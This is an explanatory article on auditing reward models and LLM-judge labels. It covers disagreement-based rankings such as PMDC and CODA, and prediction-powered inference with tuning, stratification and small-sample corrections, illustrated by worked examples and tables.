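One of the selected prompts was about what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored a shorter answer 0.907 and a more detailed one 0.319, a gap of 0.588. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a gap of −0.149. The discrepancy is the difference between the two gaps, 0.737.

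The team took the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, 450 in total, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in each. A reward model won a comparison when Claude agreed with it and not with the other model. The team then converted the wins into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same equation that turns reward scores into probabilities.

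| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
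| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The order differed substantially from the same models' order on RewardBench 2. Most strikingly, the last-place model ranks much higher there, and the team concludes that fixed test sets may overestimate its robustness.

Each percentage in the table is how often a reward model agreed with the judge when it disagreed with another reward model, not its overall accuracy. When two models make opposite picks, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average rate across all contests has to be close to 50%, however good or bad the models are. The ten rates average 49.9%. Seven of the ten models agreed with the judge less than half the time, but that doesn't mean they would do worse than a coin flip on ordinary pairs.

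The 450 contests also cover at most 4.5% of the pairs in the pool. The pool consists of rewritten test questions, with answers from a random mix of language models, so its distribution differs from what any company's users or training runs produce.

Even the ranking may differ from the ranking by accuracy on the pool. Suppose two reward models disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 pairs, and the first is right on nine of the ten largest discrepancies but on only 40% of the rest. PMDC would rank the first model higher, although it is 2.9 points less accurate across the pool. The rescaling can also affect the result, because a single extreme score widens a model's range and pushes its other rescaled scores closer together. Most of the largest discrepancies then come from pairs where the other model has a large score gap.

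The ranking is better evidence about large mistakes. A model that does badly in PMDC often gives a response a large lead that the judge considers undeserved. Those mistakes are among the most damaging in training, because a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. A last-place ranking is a good reason to inspect a reward model's confident picks, but not to reject the model without measuring its error rate on the company's own outputs.

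### How far to trust the PMDC results

The team checked the judge on 200 of the selected pairs. Three natural language processing researchers chose the better response in each pair, and their majority view matched Claude's on 94.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 92.5% and GLM-4-Plus's on 93%. The three model judges agreed with one another on 94.5% to 96% of pairs.

Agreement that high suggests that the pairs on which reward models differ most are not especially hard for people to judge. It doesn't show that doctors or lawyers would agree with the judge, since the researchers were not experts in most of the subjects. Some verdicts are also matters of taste. In the lemming example, both answers correctly explained that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and the judge preferred the one with more background. The instructions called for both conciseness and depth, so a different judge could reasonably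 have chosen the shorter one.

When the team repeated the process five times with new prompts and answers, most models kept the same rank or moved by one place. Using five pairs per match-up gave nearly the same ranking as using 100. When the team instead drew ten pairs per match-up at random from the whole pool, the ranks varied much more between runs.

Random sampling was bound to do badly in that test. If two models disagree on 15% of pairs, a random draw of ten contains 1.5 disagreements on average and none at all 20% of the time. A fairer comparison would draw ten pairs at random from the disagreements, which would give a similar number of informative pairs without favouring extreme cases. The team didn't report that test, so it's unclear how much of the stability comes from choosing the largest discrepancies. A stable result can also be inaccurate, because a method that always samples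 the same unusual pairs will keep giving the same answer, whether or not that answer holds for the rest of the pool.

The selected pairs may be useful for repairing reward models. The team trained a version of ArmoRM on 4,500 of them, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its scores fell by 5.4 points in one category and by 1.6 points on safety. The team didn't train a second version on 4,500 random pairs, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the selection or from more data.

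### Choosing the best of many models

The two-model identity also holds for larger groups. A pair on which every reward model makes the same pick affects their accuracies equally, so an auditor can rank the models correctly from a random sample of the pairs on which they don't all agree. The ranking can be wrong if the auditor labels only the most contested pairs.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, tested this approach on 26 image and text classification tasks, each with 9 to 240 candidate models. After each of the first 100 labels, they measured how much less accurate the model currently in the lead was than the best one, and added up these gaps to get the cumulative regret. Always labelling the item the models disagreed on most led to higher regret than random sampling on 14 of the 26 tasks. Its regret was nearly four times that of random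 sampling on one task, and about 3% of it on another.

Their own method, CODA, uses disagreement more carefully:

1. It combines all the models' predictions into a provisional answer for each item and uses these answers to make a first guess at each model's strengths and weaknesses.
2. It computes the probability that each model is the best one.
3. For every unlabelled item, it calculates how much an expert's answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and it sends the expert the most useful item.
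4. It updates its estimates of every model with the expert's answer and returns to step 2.

CODA had the lowest regret of six methods on 18 of the 26 tasks. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. An auditor with 200 expert labels could therefore choose between many reward models and still have labels left to measure the winner's error rate. That measurement needs a separate random or weighted sample, because CODA chooses items to help rank the models.

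CODA also did much worse than random sampling on two tasks, with 6.1 times the regret on a test of sentence grammar and 2.3 times the regret on a test of toxic comments. Both tests had far more items in one category than in the other, and some of the models strongly favoured one answer. On the grammar test, CODA eventually chose a model that gave the same answer to every question.

Comparison pairs avoid this trap if the auditor randomizes the order of the responses, since each position is then correct about half the time. Shared errors remain a risk because CODA's initial estimates rely on the models' consensus. If most of the candidate reward models learned the same lay preference, the one that agrees with the experts will look like the worst until expert labels correct the estimate. Kay and colleagues didn't test CODA on reward models, so a company that uses it to choose one should compare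 CODA's choice with the result from a modest random sample of disagreements.

### Test sets built from one model's failures

Companies often save the mistakes they find in a reward model and use them to test its successors. Such a test set is biased against the model that made the mistakes. Suppose the company collects all 1,400 pairs that its reward model gets wrong. That model scores 0% on them. The second reward model from the earlier comparison gets 600 of them right and scores 43%, even though its overall error rate is higher, at 17% against 14%.

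A retrained version of the same model would also appear to have improved even if it had not. If its error rate was still 14% but half its mistakes fell on different pairs, it would get half of the old failures right. To find the new mistakes, the company has to label some pairs that the old model got right.

Including both models' failures restores the correct order. The two models are wrong together on 800 pairs, and exactly one is wrong on another 1,500, so the combined set has 2,300 pairs. The first model gets 900 of them right, or 39%, and the second gets 600, or 26%. This 13-point gap is still far larger than the true gap of 3 points, because the set leaves out the 7,700 pairs that both models get right. Multiplying the gap by the set's share of the pool, 23%, gives the correct 3 points.

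## Correcting cheap labels with expert labels

So far the auditor has used the judge's 10,000 labels only to sort the pool into groups. The labels also give an estimate of the reward model's error rate: 20%, the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with it. That estimate is six points too high, but the auditor can estimate the excess from a random sample of expert labels and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI) and applied it in fields such as astronomy, ecology and protein research, where machine predictions are far cheaper than measurements.

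### The correction step by step

Let $f_i = 1$ if the judge disagrees with the reward model on pair $i$, and $f_i = 0$ if it agrees. A pair with $f_i = 1$ is one that the judge has flagged as an error. As before, $e_i = 1$ if the expert finds a real error. The audit then has four steps:

1. Average the judge's flags over the whole pool. Here that gives 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%.
2. Draw 200 pairs at random from the whole pool and send them to experts.
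3. On those 200 pairs, subtract each expert verdict from the judge's flag and average the differences. The result is the judge's average mistake.
4. Subtract the average mistake from the figure in step 1.

With $s$ for the set of $n$ labelled pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in s}(f_i - e_i)$$

Suppose the random draw contains 46 pairs from group B, six more than that group's share. The experts find 23 errors among them and 8 among the 154 pairs from group A, for a total of 31. The judge flagged 46 of the 200 pairs, so it overstates the error rate in this sample by 15 / 200 = 7.5 points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 20% gives a PPI estimate of 12.5%. The expert labels alone would have given 15.5%.

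The proof that PPI is unbiased takes three lines. Call the judge's flag rate over the whole pool $F$ and the true error rate $p$. Over repeated random draws, the flag rate in the sample averages $F$ and the error rate in the sample averages $p$, so

$$\text{average estimate} = F - (F - p) = p$$

The judge's flag rate cancels out on average, however far it is from the truth, so a bad judge affects only the variance of the estimate. If the judge flagged every pair, step 1 would give 100%, the average mistake would be 86 points, and the estimates would still average 14%. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) proves a general version of this for any fixed predictor and for quantities other than averages.

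The proof requires the expert-labelled pairs to be a random draw from the pool, and the flags not to depend on which pairs the experts labelled. The second condition fails if the company fine-tunes the judge on the same 200 labels. In the extreme case, the judge memorises the labels and makes no mistakes on those pairs, so the measured correction is zero and the audit reports the uncorrected flag rate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) solves this by rotating the labels. The auditor could divide 200 labels into five sets of 40, train five judges on 160 labels each, and measure each judge's mistakes on the 40 it has not seen. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than setting aside some labels for training and using only the rest for the correction.

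### Variance and power tuning

The average of $f_i$ over the whole pool is known, so all the uncertainty comes from the correction, whose variance is the variance of $f_i - e_i$ divided by $n$. In the example, that difference is 1 on the 1,000 sound picks that the judge flagged, −1 on the 400 errors it missed, and 0 on every other pair. The mean is 0.06 and the mean square is 0.14, so the variance of the difference is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. With 200 expert labels, the standard error is 2.6 points. The same expert labels alone give a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 labels makes the estimate slightly less precise.

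The correction is too strong. The draw above had a flag rate of 23%, three points above the pool's, so PPI lowered the estimate by three points. But only half the pairs in group B are errors, and group A has some errors too, so the three extra points in group B raise the sample's error rate by only about 1.4 points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this in *PPI++* by multiplying the correction by a factor, λ:

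$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{e} + \lambda\,(F - \bar{f})$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the error rate that the experts found in the labelled pairs, $\bar{f}$ is the judge's flag rate on those same pairs, and $F$ is its flag rate over the whole pool. With λ = 0, the estimate uses the expert labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI estimate. The bracket averages zero over repeated draws, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ that the auditor fixes in advance. The variance is

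$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(e) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(e,f) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(f)\right]$$

which is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(e,f)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

The judge flags a real error on 10% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.072. The variance of the flags is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so the best λ is 0.072 / 0.16 = 0.45. This lowers the variance per label from 0.120 to 0.088 and the standard error to 2.1 points. Choosing λ this way is called power tuning.

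The table applies all three versions to the same draw, with standard errors estimated from those 200 labels.

| λ | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert labels alone) | 15.5% | 2.6 | 10.5% to 20.5% |
| 1 (original PPI) | 12.5% | 2.7 | 7.1% to 17.9% |
| 0.45 (tuned) | 14.2% | 2.2 | 9.9% to 18.4% |

The exact value of λ matters little. Any value between 0 and 0.9 gives a lower variance than expert labels alone, and 0.3 or 0.6 would give almost all of the possible reduction. The auditor estimates λ from the expert labels, which works well with hundreds of labels but can fail with a few dozen, as the next section explains. The formula in *PPI++* also divides λ by 1 + n/N, because it assumes that the labelled pairs are separate from the pool, and this would change 0.45 to 0.44.

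Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested power tuning on simulated data with 10,000 predictions, each equal to the true value plus random noise. When the noise was a tenth as large as the variation in the data, tuned PPI performed like the original. When the noise and variation were equal, it clearly beat both the original and the labelled data alone. When the noise was twice as large as the variation, it performed like the labelled data alone. The formula gives best tuning values of about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2 for these three cases.

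At the best λ, the variance depends on the judge only through ρ, the correlation between its flags and the real errors:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

The correlation in the example is 0.52 and its square is 0.27, so the corrected estimate from 200 labels is as precise as an uncorrected one from 200 / 0.73 = 274 randomly drawn labels. The auditor would need a correlation of 0.71 to halve the number of labels. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so a judge that flagged exactly the wrong group, A instead of B, would have a best λ of −0.45 and save just as many labels.

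Some auditors instead correct the judge's figure with the sensitivity and specificity formula from the first section. They estimate both properties from the expert labels and solve the formula for the true rate. With 200 random labels, this has nearly the same effect as setting λ to 1 / (0.714 + 0.884 − 1) = 1.67. It removes the bias, but the standard error is 4.0 points, much larger than with the expert labels alone.

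### Why grouping gives the same result

For a yes-or-no signal, the covariance divided by the variance equals the difference between the two groups' averages. The best λ is therefore 0.45, the gap between the groups' error rates of 50% and 5%. This is also why the tuned standard error, 2.1 points, is the same as the one for proportional stratification by the judge's verdict.

The estimates themselves match too. Let $q$ be group B's share of the sample and $W_B$ its share of the pool, and estimate λ as the gap between the error rates that the experts found in the two groups. Then

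$$\underbrace{(1-q)\,\hat{p}_A + q\,\hat{p}_B}_{\text{expert labels alone}} + (\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A)(W_B - q) = (1-W_B)\,\hat{p}_A + W_B\,\hat{p}_B$$

The right-hand side is the post-stratified estimate, which is about as precise as proportional stratification. For the draw above it is 0.8 × 8/154 + 0.2 × 23/46 = 14.2%, as in the table.

Once pairs are grouped by the judge's verdict, using PPI to correct the judge within each group doesn't improve the estimate. Every pair in group A has a flag of 0 and every pair in group B has a flag of 1, so the flag rate in a sample from either group always equals the rate in the whole group, and the correction is zero for any λ. Neyman allocation, which sends more labels to group B, still helps, but its standard error is 1.9 points with or without PPI.

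Survey statisticians have used these formulas since the 1970s. Government surveys often have some information about every person in a population, such as age or a past tax record, and an expensive measurement for only a few. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the original PPI formula for an average is identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues had already noted that their formula for an average was the difference estimator. The tuned version is the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. According to Mozer, PPI adds a recipe for quantities other than averages and easy-to-use software.

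Survey statisticians usually treat the population as fixed, so their interval would be for the error rate on these 10,000 pairs. PPI usually treats the pool as a sample from an endless supply of similar pairs, so its interval would be for the error rate across that supply. The fixed-pool formula multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, or 0.98, and the PPI formula adds a small term for the randomness of the pool. Either adjustment changes the standard error in the example by about 1% or less.

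### What a graded signal can add

A judge can often give a probability that the reward model is wrong, or the auditor can query the judge ten times and count how often it flags the pair. Either score can distinguish between pairs that a single verdict would put in the same group.

Suppose the judge's probabilities sort the pool into four sets: 4,000 pairs with a true error rate of 2%, 4,000 with 8%, 1,000 with 20% and 1,000 with 80%. The first two sets make up group A and the others group B, and the overall error rate is still 14%. Suppose also that the judge is calibrated, so the probability it gives each pair, which the auditor uses as $f_i$, matches the true rate in its set. The best λ is then 1, and the remaining variance is the average of $f_i(1 - f_i)$, which is 0.069. The standard error falls to 1.9 points with the same pairs sent to the experts.

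Real judges are often overconfident. If this one gave the four sets probabilities of 1%, 5%, 60% and 95%, the best λ would be 0.68 and the standard error 2.0 points.

| What the judge supplies | λ | Standard error, in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, original PPI | 1 | 2.6 | 177 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, tuned | 0.45 | 2.1 | 274 |
| Overconfident probability, tuned | 0.68 | 2.0 | 315 |
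| Calibrated probability | 1 | 1.9 | 348 |

A single λ can stretch or shrink the judge's probabilities but can't change their order or relative spacing. Mozer recommends grouping items by predicted value and post-stratifying, a remedy from survey practice. With the four sets as groups, the overconfident judge would give the same 1.9 points as the calibrated one, because only the sorting into groups would matter.

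Lee and Kim show that PPI reaches the best precision possible for this kind of method when the prediction for each item equals its true expected value. This is stricter than calibration on average. A judge that gave every pair a 14% chance of error would be calibrated on average, but its signal would be useless because it would never vary. The results of Merlo and colleagues suggested that a judge's stated confidence may also be a weak signal.

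### Correcting each group separately

A single correction for the whole pool is enough to estimate the overall error rate, but it can mislead an auditor who compares parts of the pool. Suppose half the pairs are about cardiology and half about dermatology, and the reward model's error rate is 14% in both. The judge's labels give estimates of 16% for cardiology and 24% for dermatology. These estimates are too high by an average of 6 points, and subtracting 6 from both gives 10% and 18%, an 8-point gap that doesn't exist. Mozer derives this bias for experiments that compare two groups of people and points out that more labels don't reduce it. To compare domains, the auditor has to measure the judge's error in each one and subtract it from that domain's estimate.

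Fisch, Maynez and colleagues at Google DeepMind correct the judge's labels separately in each group in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). The auditor takes a stratified sample, runs tuned PPI in each group with its own λ, and averages the results, weighting by group size. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with many labels and proportional allocation, the variance of an estimated average is never higher than with ordinary tuned PPI, even if every group uses the same λ. When the judge has labelled the whole pool, the gain comes from differences between groups in the average of $e - \lambda f$, the part of the error rate that the judge's signal doesn't explain. With the yes-or-no judge and λ = 0.45, that average is 5% in group A and 50% − 45% = 5% in group B, so grouping adds nothing there.

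The allocation rule is Neyman's, applied to what the judge fails to predict:

$$n_g \propto W_g \sqrt{\text{Var}(e - \lambda_g f \text{ within group } g)}$$

The auditor doesn't know these variances before buying labels, so Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the judge's confidence. For the calibrated judge above, each group's estimated variance is the average of $f(1-f)$, which is 0.047 in group A and 0.16 in group B. The rule gives 137 labels to group A and 63 to group B, and the standard error falls from 1.86 points to 1.79. Misleading confidence, like any bad guess about the groups, would make the allocation less efficient but would not bias the final estimate.

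The gains in their experiments were larger. In simulations with two groups, the method did no better than ordinary tuned PPI when the judge behaved the same way in both. When the judge's bias or noise differed between the groups, ordinary PPI barely improved on human labels alone, and the stratified version was much better. They then used three real datasets, with ten groups formed from the automatic rater's scores:

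- Seahorse has 2,727 machine-written summaries, rated on whether the source document supports them.
- AttributedQA has 1,000 human ratings and 3,000 automatic ones of whether a system's answers are correct and supported by a linked document.
- Galaxy has 16,743 images that people and an image classifier sorted into spiral galaxies and others.

At best, stratifying increased the reduction in interval width, compared with using human labels alone, from 10% to 20% on Seahorse, from 20% to 30% on AttributedQA and from 25% to 35% on Galaxy. On Seahorse, 300 human ratings combined with the automatic rater reportedly gave about the same precision as 600 without it. Doubling the effective sample size narrows an interval by 29%, more than the 20% reduction on Seahorse, so the reduction must have varied with the number of ratings.

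Their theory guarantees coverage only when each group has many labels, but an audit of 200 labels split evenly into ten groups has 20 per group. The method also assumes that the auditor controls the sampling within each group, so it doesn't directly apply to labels that a company already has. Post-stratification does apply to those labels, at least for estimating a plain error rate.

Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derived the exact variance of the stratified estimate in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*. They found that grouping consistently helps when the size or scatter of the model's mistakes differs between groups, and they tested it with ChatGPT scores on data from an education trial and a large collection of text. Other work changes the correction itself. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses the scarce expert labels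 to learn a correction to an existing judge instead of a single λ, and compares this with the method of Fisch and colleagues on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) replaces the subtraction with a maximum-likelihood fit that limits how bad the judge can be, and also has a stratified version. An auditor who doesn't want to program these methods can use GLIDE, the software library described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). That paper lists stratified PPI among the useful variants, along with resampling methods for small samples and designs that sample more often where the judge is unsure.

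### Savings in real evaluations

One of the clearest tests with very few labels is *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026). It uses a public dataset of shopping searches to measure precision at four, the share of the top four results that are relevant. People labelled the results of 30 searches, and a language-model judge labelled the results of 60,000.

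| Labels used | Standard error | Cost of the judge | Human-labelled searches needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 human-labelled searches | 4.45 | none | 30 |
| The same, plus Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | $79 | 40 |
| The same, plus Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | $946 | 48 |

Using Sonnet saved the equivalent of about 18 human-labelled searches, at a cost of roughly $51 per search saved. Haiku saved about 10, at $8 each. A three-minute expert label costs $12.50 at the $250 an hour used in the first section. Most of the spending on Sonnet was unnecessary, because Divekar found that 3,000 judged searches gave almost the same standard error as 60,000. Judging only 3,000 would bring the cost below $3 per search saved.

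The theory predicts this plateau. If the judge labels $U$ items beyond the $n$ that people label, PPI cuts the variance by a fraction $\rho^2 \times U/(U+n)$. When $U = n$, PPI achieves half of the maximum reduction, $\rho^2$. At 100 judged items per human label, it achieves 99%, so at that point a better judge would reduce the variance more than a larger pool would.

Divekar also describes a test at Amazon that used 100 human labels, two hours of expert work and 8,400 judge labels to rank three versions of a search system. The judge alone couldn't separate them, because it overrated all three by similar amounts. A live trial with customers confirmed the corrected ranking, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random ordering of three systems would be right one time in six. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), the full paper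 on the method, reports that it needs as few as 100 human-labelled searches and 10,000 unlabelled ones.

An auditor also has to decide which judge to use. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied the equivalent question for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They used six datasets from an annual translation competition, each with 11 to 17 translation systems and 25 to 35 automatic metrics that score translations. To estimate how much better one system is than another, they applied PPI to the difference between the two systems' scores on the same text.

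The experiments drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 without, and repeated this 1,000 times. GEMBA, a language-model metric, gave very narrow intervals when used alone, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference, instead of the intended 95%. Correcting GEMBA with human scores raised this share to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. MetricX, a learned metric, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older metric that counts matching phrases.

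Gao and colleagues ranked the metrics by the squared correlation between a metric's score differences and the human ones for each pair of systems, averaged over all pairs. They call this average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means the same precision takes about 40% fewer human scores. The resulting ranking differs substantially from those of the usual measures, which are based on how closely a metric agrees with people about the order of the systems. The ratio also separates metrics better. On the Japanese-English dataset, its differences were significant for 500 of the 595 pairs of metrics, compared with 338 for the agreement measure the competition has recently used. These results cover only machine translation, and Gao and colleagues don't model disagreement between human raters.

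In the example audit, the equivalent ratio is the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the reward model's real errors. It is 27%, which would reduce the number of expert labels needed from 200 to 146. Accuracy is a poor substitute for this ratio. The example's judge is right on 86% of pairs, but a copy of the reward model used as the judge would be equally accurate and save no labels, because it would never flag an error. An auditor can compare several judges on expert labels from an earlier audit, without collecting new ones, but the estimated ratio tends to be too high in small samples. With 30 labels, a judge whose flags are unrelated to the real errors would show an average saving of about 3%, and the best of ten such judges would show considerably more.

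## When cheap labels help too little or do harm

The best λ in the example is 0.45, but the auditor has to estimate it from the same expert labels used to estimate the error rate. With only 20 labels, the estimated λ can be so far off that the combined estimate is worse than one based on the expert labels alone.

Suppose a random draw of 20 pairs contains three from group B, and the expert finds the reward model wrong on all three and right on the 17 pairs from group A. The error rates of the two groups in this sample differ by 100 percentage points, so the estimated λ is 1. The expert labels alone give 15%, and the tuned estimate is 15% + 1 × (20% − 15%) = 20%, which is further from the true 14%. Because the judge's flags match the expert's verdicts on all 20 pairs, the usual formula gives zero variance and an interval of 20% to 20%, which excludes the true rate. A complete match like this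 happens in about one in 20 audits of this size, and milder versions are common.

### The cost of estimating λ

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proved that tuned PPI is never less precise than expert labels alone, but the proof holds only as the number of expert labels grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, derived the exact variance for any number of labels. Their main result covers cross-fitting, in which the auditor splits the expert labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. For a very large pool, the variance is

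$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(e) - \frac{\text{Cov}(e,f)^2}{\text{Var}(f)}\right] + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\text{mean squared error of the estimated covariance}}{\text{Var}(f)} + \text{a smaller term}$$

The bracket is the variance with a perfectly chosen λ, and the terms after it are the variance added by estimating λ. If the typical error in the estimated covariance is larger than the covariance itself, cheap labels make the estimate worse.

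In the example, a perfect λ would lower the variance by 27%. Estimating λ from 20 labels adds back 31% of the original variance, so the auditor would do slightly better without the judge. The judge starts to help at 24 labels. The added variance falls to 12% with 50 labels and 3% with 200. With 200 labels, the effective sample size is 263, compared with 274 for a perfect λ.

When the cheap and expert labels are both normally distributed, cross-fitted PPI beats expert labels alone only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2 - 2}$. If the auditor uses all the labels both to choose λ and to estimate the error rate, the threshold is $1/\sqrt{n-2}$.

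| Expert labels | Correlation needed, same labels used twice | Correlation needed, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The bell-curve rule is optimistic for yes-or-no labels. Under this rule, the example's judge, with a correlation of 0.52, should help from 12 labels onwards, which is half the true number. Mani and colleagues found a similar gap on a dataset of yes-or-no protein labels with predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The correlation was 0.81, so the rule gives a minimum of 8 labels with cross-fitting, but the predictions improved the estimate only with about 20 or more.

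For yes-or-no labels, an auditor can map which method is best by first stating plausible values for three numbers: how often the judge flags an item, how often a flag is right, and how often an unflagged item is sound. In one illustration, these were 20%, 50% and 95%. With 20 labels, the best method was expert labels alone, untuned PPI or tuned PPI, depending on where the judge fell in the plausible range. With 50 labels, tuned PPI was best throughout that range. Another auditor's range could give a different map.

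A judge whose flags have no connection to the real errors does limited damage. With n expert labels, cross-fitting then multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), which gives exactly the variance of n − 2 expert labels alone. The loss is therefore equivalent to two labels, or 10% of them when n is 20 and 1% when n is 200.

### Why intervals come out too narrow

Cross-fitting estimates each λ from only half the labels. In experiments by Mani and colleagues, using all the labels both to estimate λ and to compute the final estimate usually gave a smaller error, but reusing the labels this way has two faults.

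The estimate is biased because the upward and downward corrections don't balance over repeated audits. In the example, a draw with many pairs from group B tends to produce a high λ and so a strong downward correction, while a draw with few tends to produce a low λ and so a weak upward correction. Mani and colleagues derive a formula that divides the estimated covariance by the known variance of the flags. By that formula, the estimates average 1.35 points too low with 20 labels and 0.14 points too low with 200.

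The standard error is also too small. The usual formula treats λ as if the auditor had fixed it in advance, and estimates the variance as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\widehat{\text{Var}}(e) - \frac{\widehat{\text{Cov}}(e,f)^2}{\text{Var}(f)}\right]$$

The subtracted term is a square, so the formula can never give a variance higher than that of the expert labels alone, even when the judge makes the estimate worse. With 20 labels and a judge that flags at random, the formula gives a variance that is on average about 5% below that of the expert labels alone, while the true variance would be about 5% above it if the data were normally distributed.

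Even with the good predictions in the AlphaFold data, intervals from 20 labels used twice contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from expert labels alone or from cross-fitting. After added noise lowered the correlation to 0.48, the cross-fitted intervals widened enough to match the coverage of expert labels alone, but the intervals from labels used twice still had lower coverage.

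### Safer ways to set λ

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, start from the fact that λ is the slope of a regression that predicts the expert's verdict from the judge's. Slopes fitted to a few points are erratic, and statisticians have standard remedies. One is ridge regression, which adds a constant α to the denominator and so pulls the slope towards zero:

$$\lambda_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\widehat{\text{Cov}}(e,f)}{\widehat{\text{Var}}(f) + \alpha}$$

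In the unlucky draw above, the estimated covariance and variance are both 0.134. Setting α = 0.1 lowers λ from 1 to 0.57 and the estimate from 20% to 17.9%. Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation, testing several values on labels held out from the fit.

Their other remedy replaces λf with an S-shaped curve, $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha f + \beta})$, which suits a target that can only be 0 or 1. The curve's shape matters only when the judge gives graded scores. For a yes-or-no judge, the estimate depends only on the difference between the curve's values at 0 and 1, so using the curve has the same effect as multiplying f by λ.

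Experiments with both remedies used more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models to estimate how often each model refused a request. Each of the 350 trials per setting combined a few human labels with 1,000 machine labels. On answers from one model, tuned PPI had an average error about 20% larger than human labels alone, while both remedies had an error about 10% smaller. On another model's answers, where the machine labels varied twice as much, tuned PPI cut the error by roughly 30% and the remedies did about as well. When almost all the machine labels are the same, the denominator of λ is close to zero, so small errors in the covariance cause large errors in λ.

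The gains were largest at around 20 labels. With more labels, ridge regression converged to ordinary tuned PPI. The S-shaped curve sometimes did much worse than human labels alone when the labelled set was nearly as large as the unlabelled one. Scaling the curve down prevented this.

An auditor with an earlier audit can more simply fix λ before buying any labels, which adds no bias and avoids having to estimate λ from the new labels. The auditor can also set λ to the observed gap between the groups' error rates, which is the same as post-stratifying by the judge's verdict. That estimate is unbiased whenever the sample contains pairs from both groups. The table compares the options for the example's judge.

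| Standard error, in points | 20 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Untuned PPI (λ = 1) | 8.3 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Tuned PPI, cross-fitted | 7.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Grouping by the judge's verdict | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| λ fixed in advance at 0.3 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

A rough λ of 0.3 from an old audit is at least as good as any the auditor can estimate from 20 new labels, even though it is well below the best value of 0.45. Grouping also does well, but it can still produce the zero-width interval of 20% to 20%. The auditor can avoid this by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct pick to each group when computing the standard error. In the unlucky draw, this gives a standard error of 6.3 points and an interval of about 8% to 32%, which contains the true rate.

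### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. It solves the formula for the judge's figure, given in the first section, for the true rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{judge's figure} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.20 + 0.884 - 1}{0.714 + 0.884 - 1} = 0.14$$

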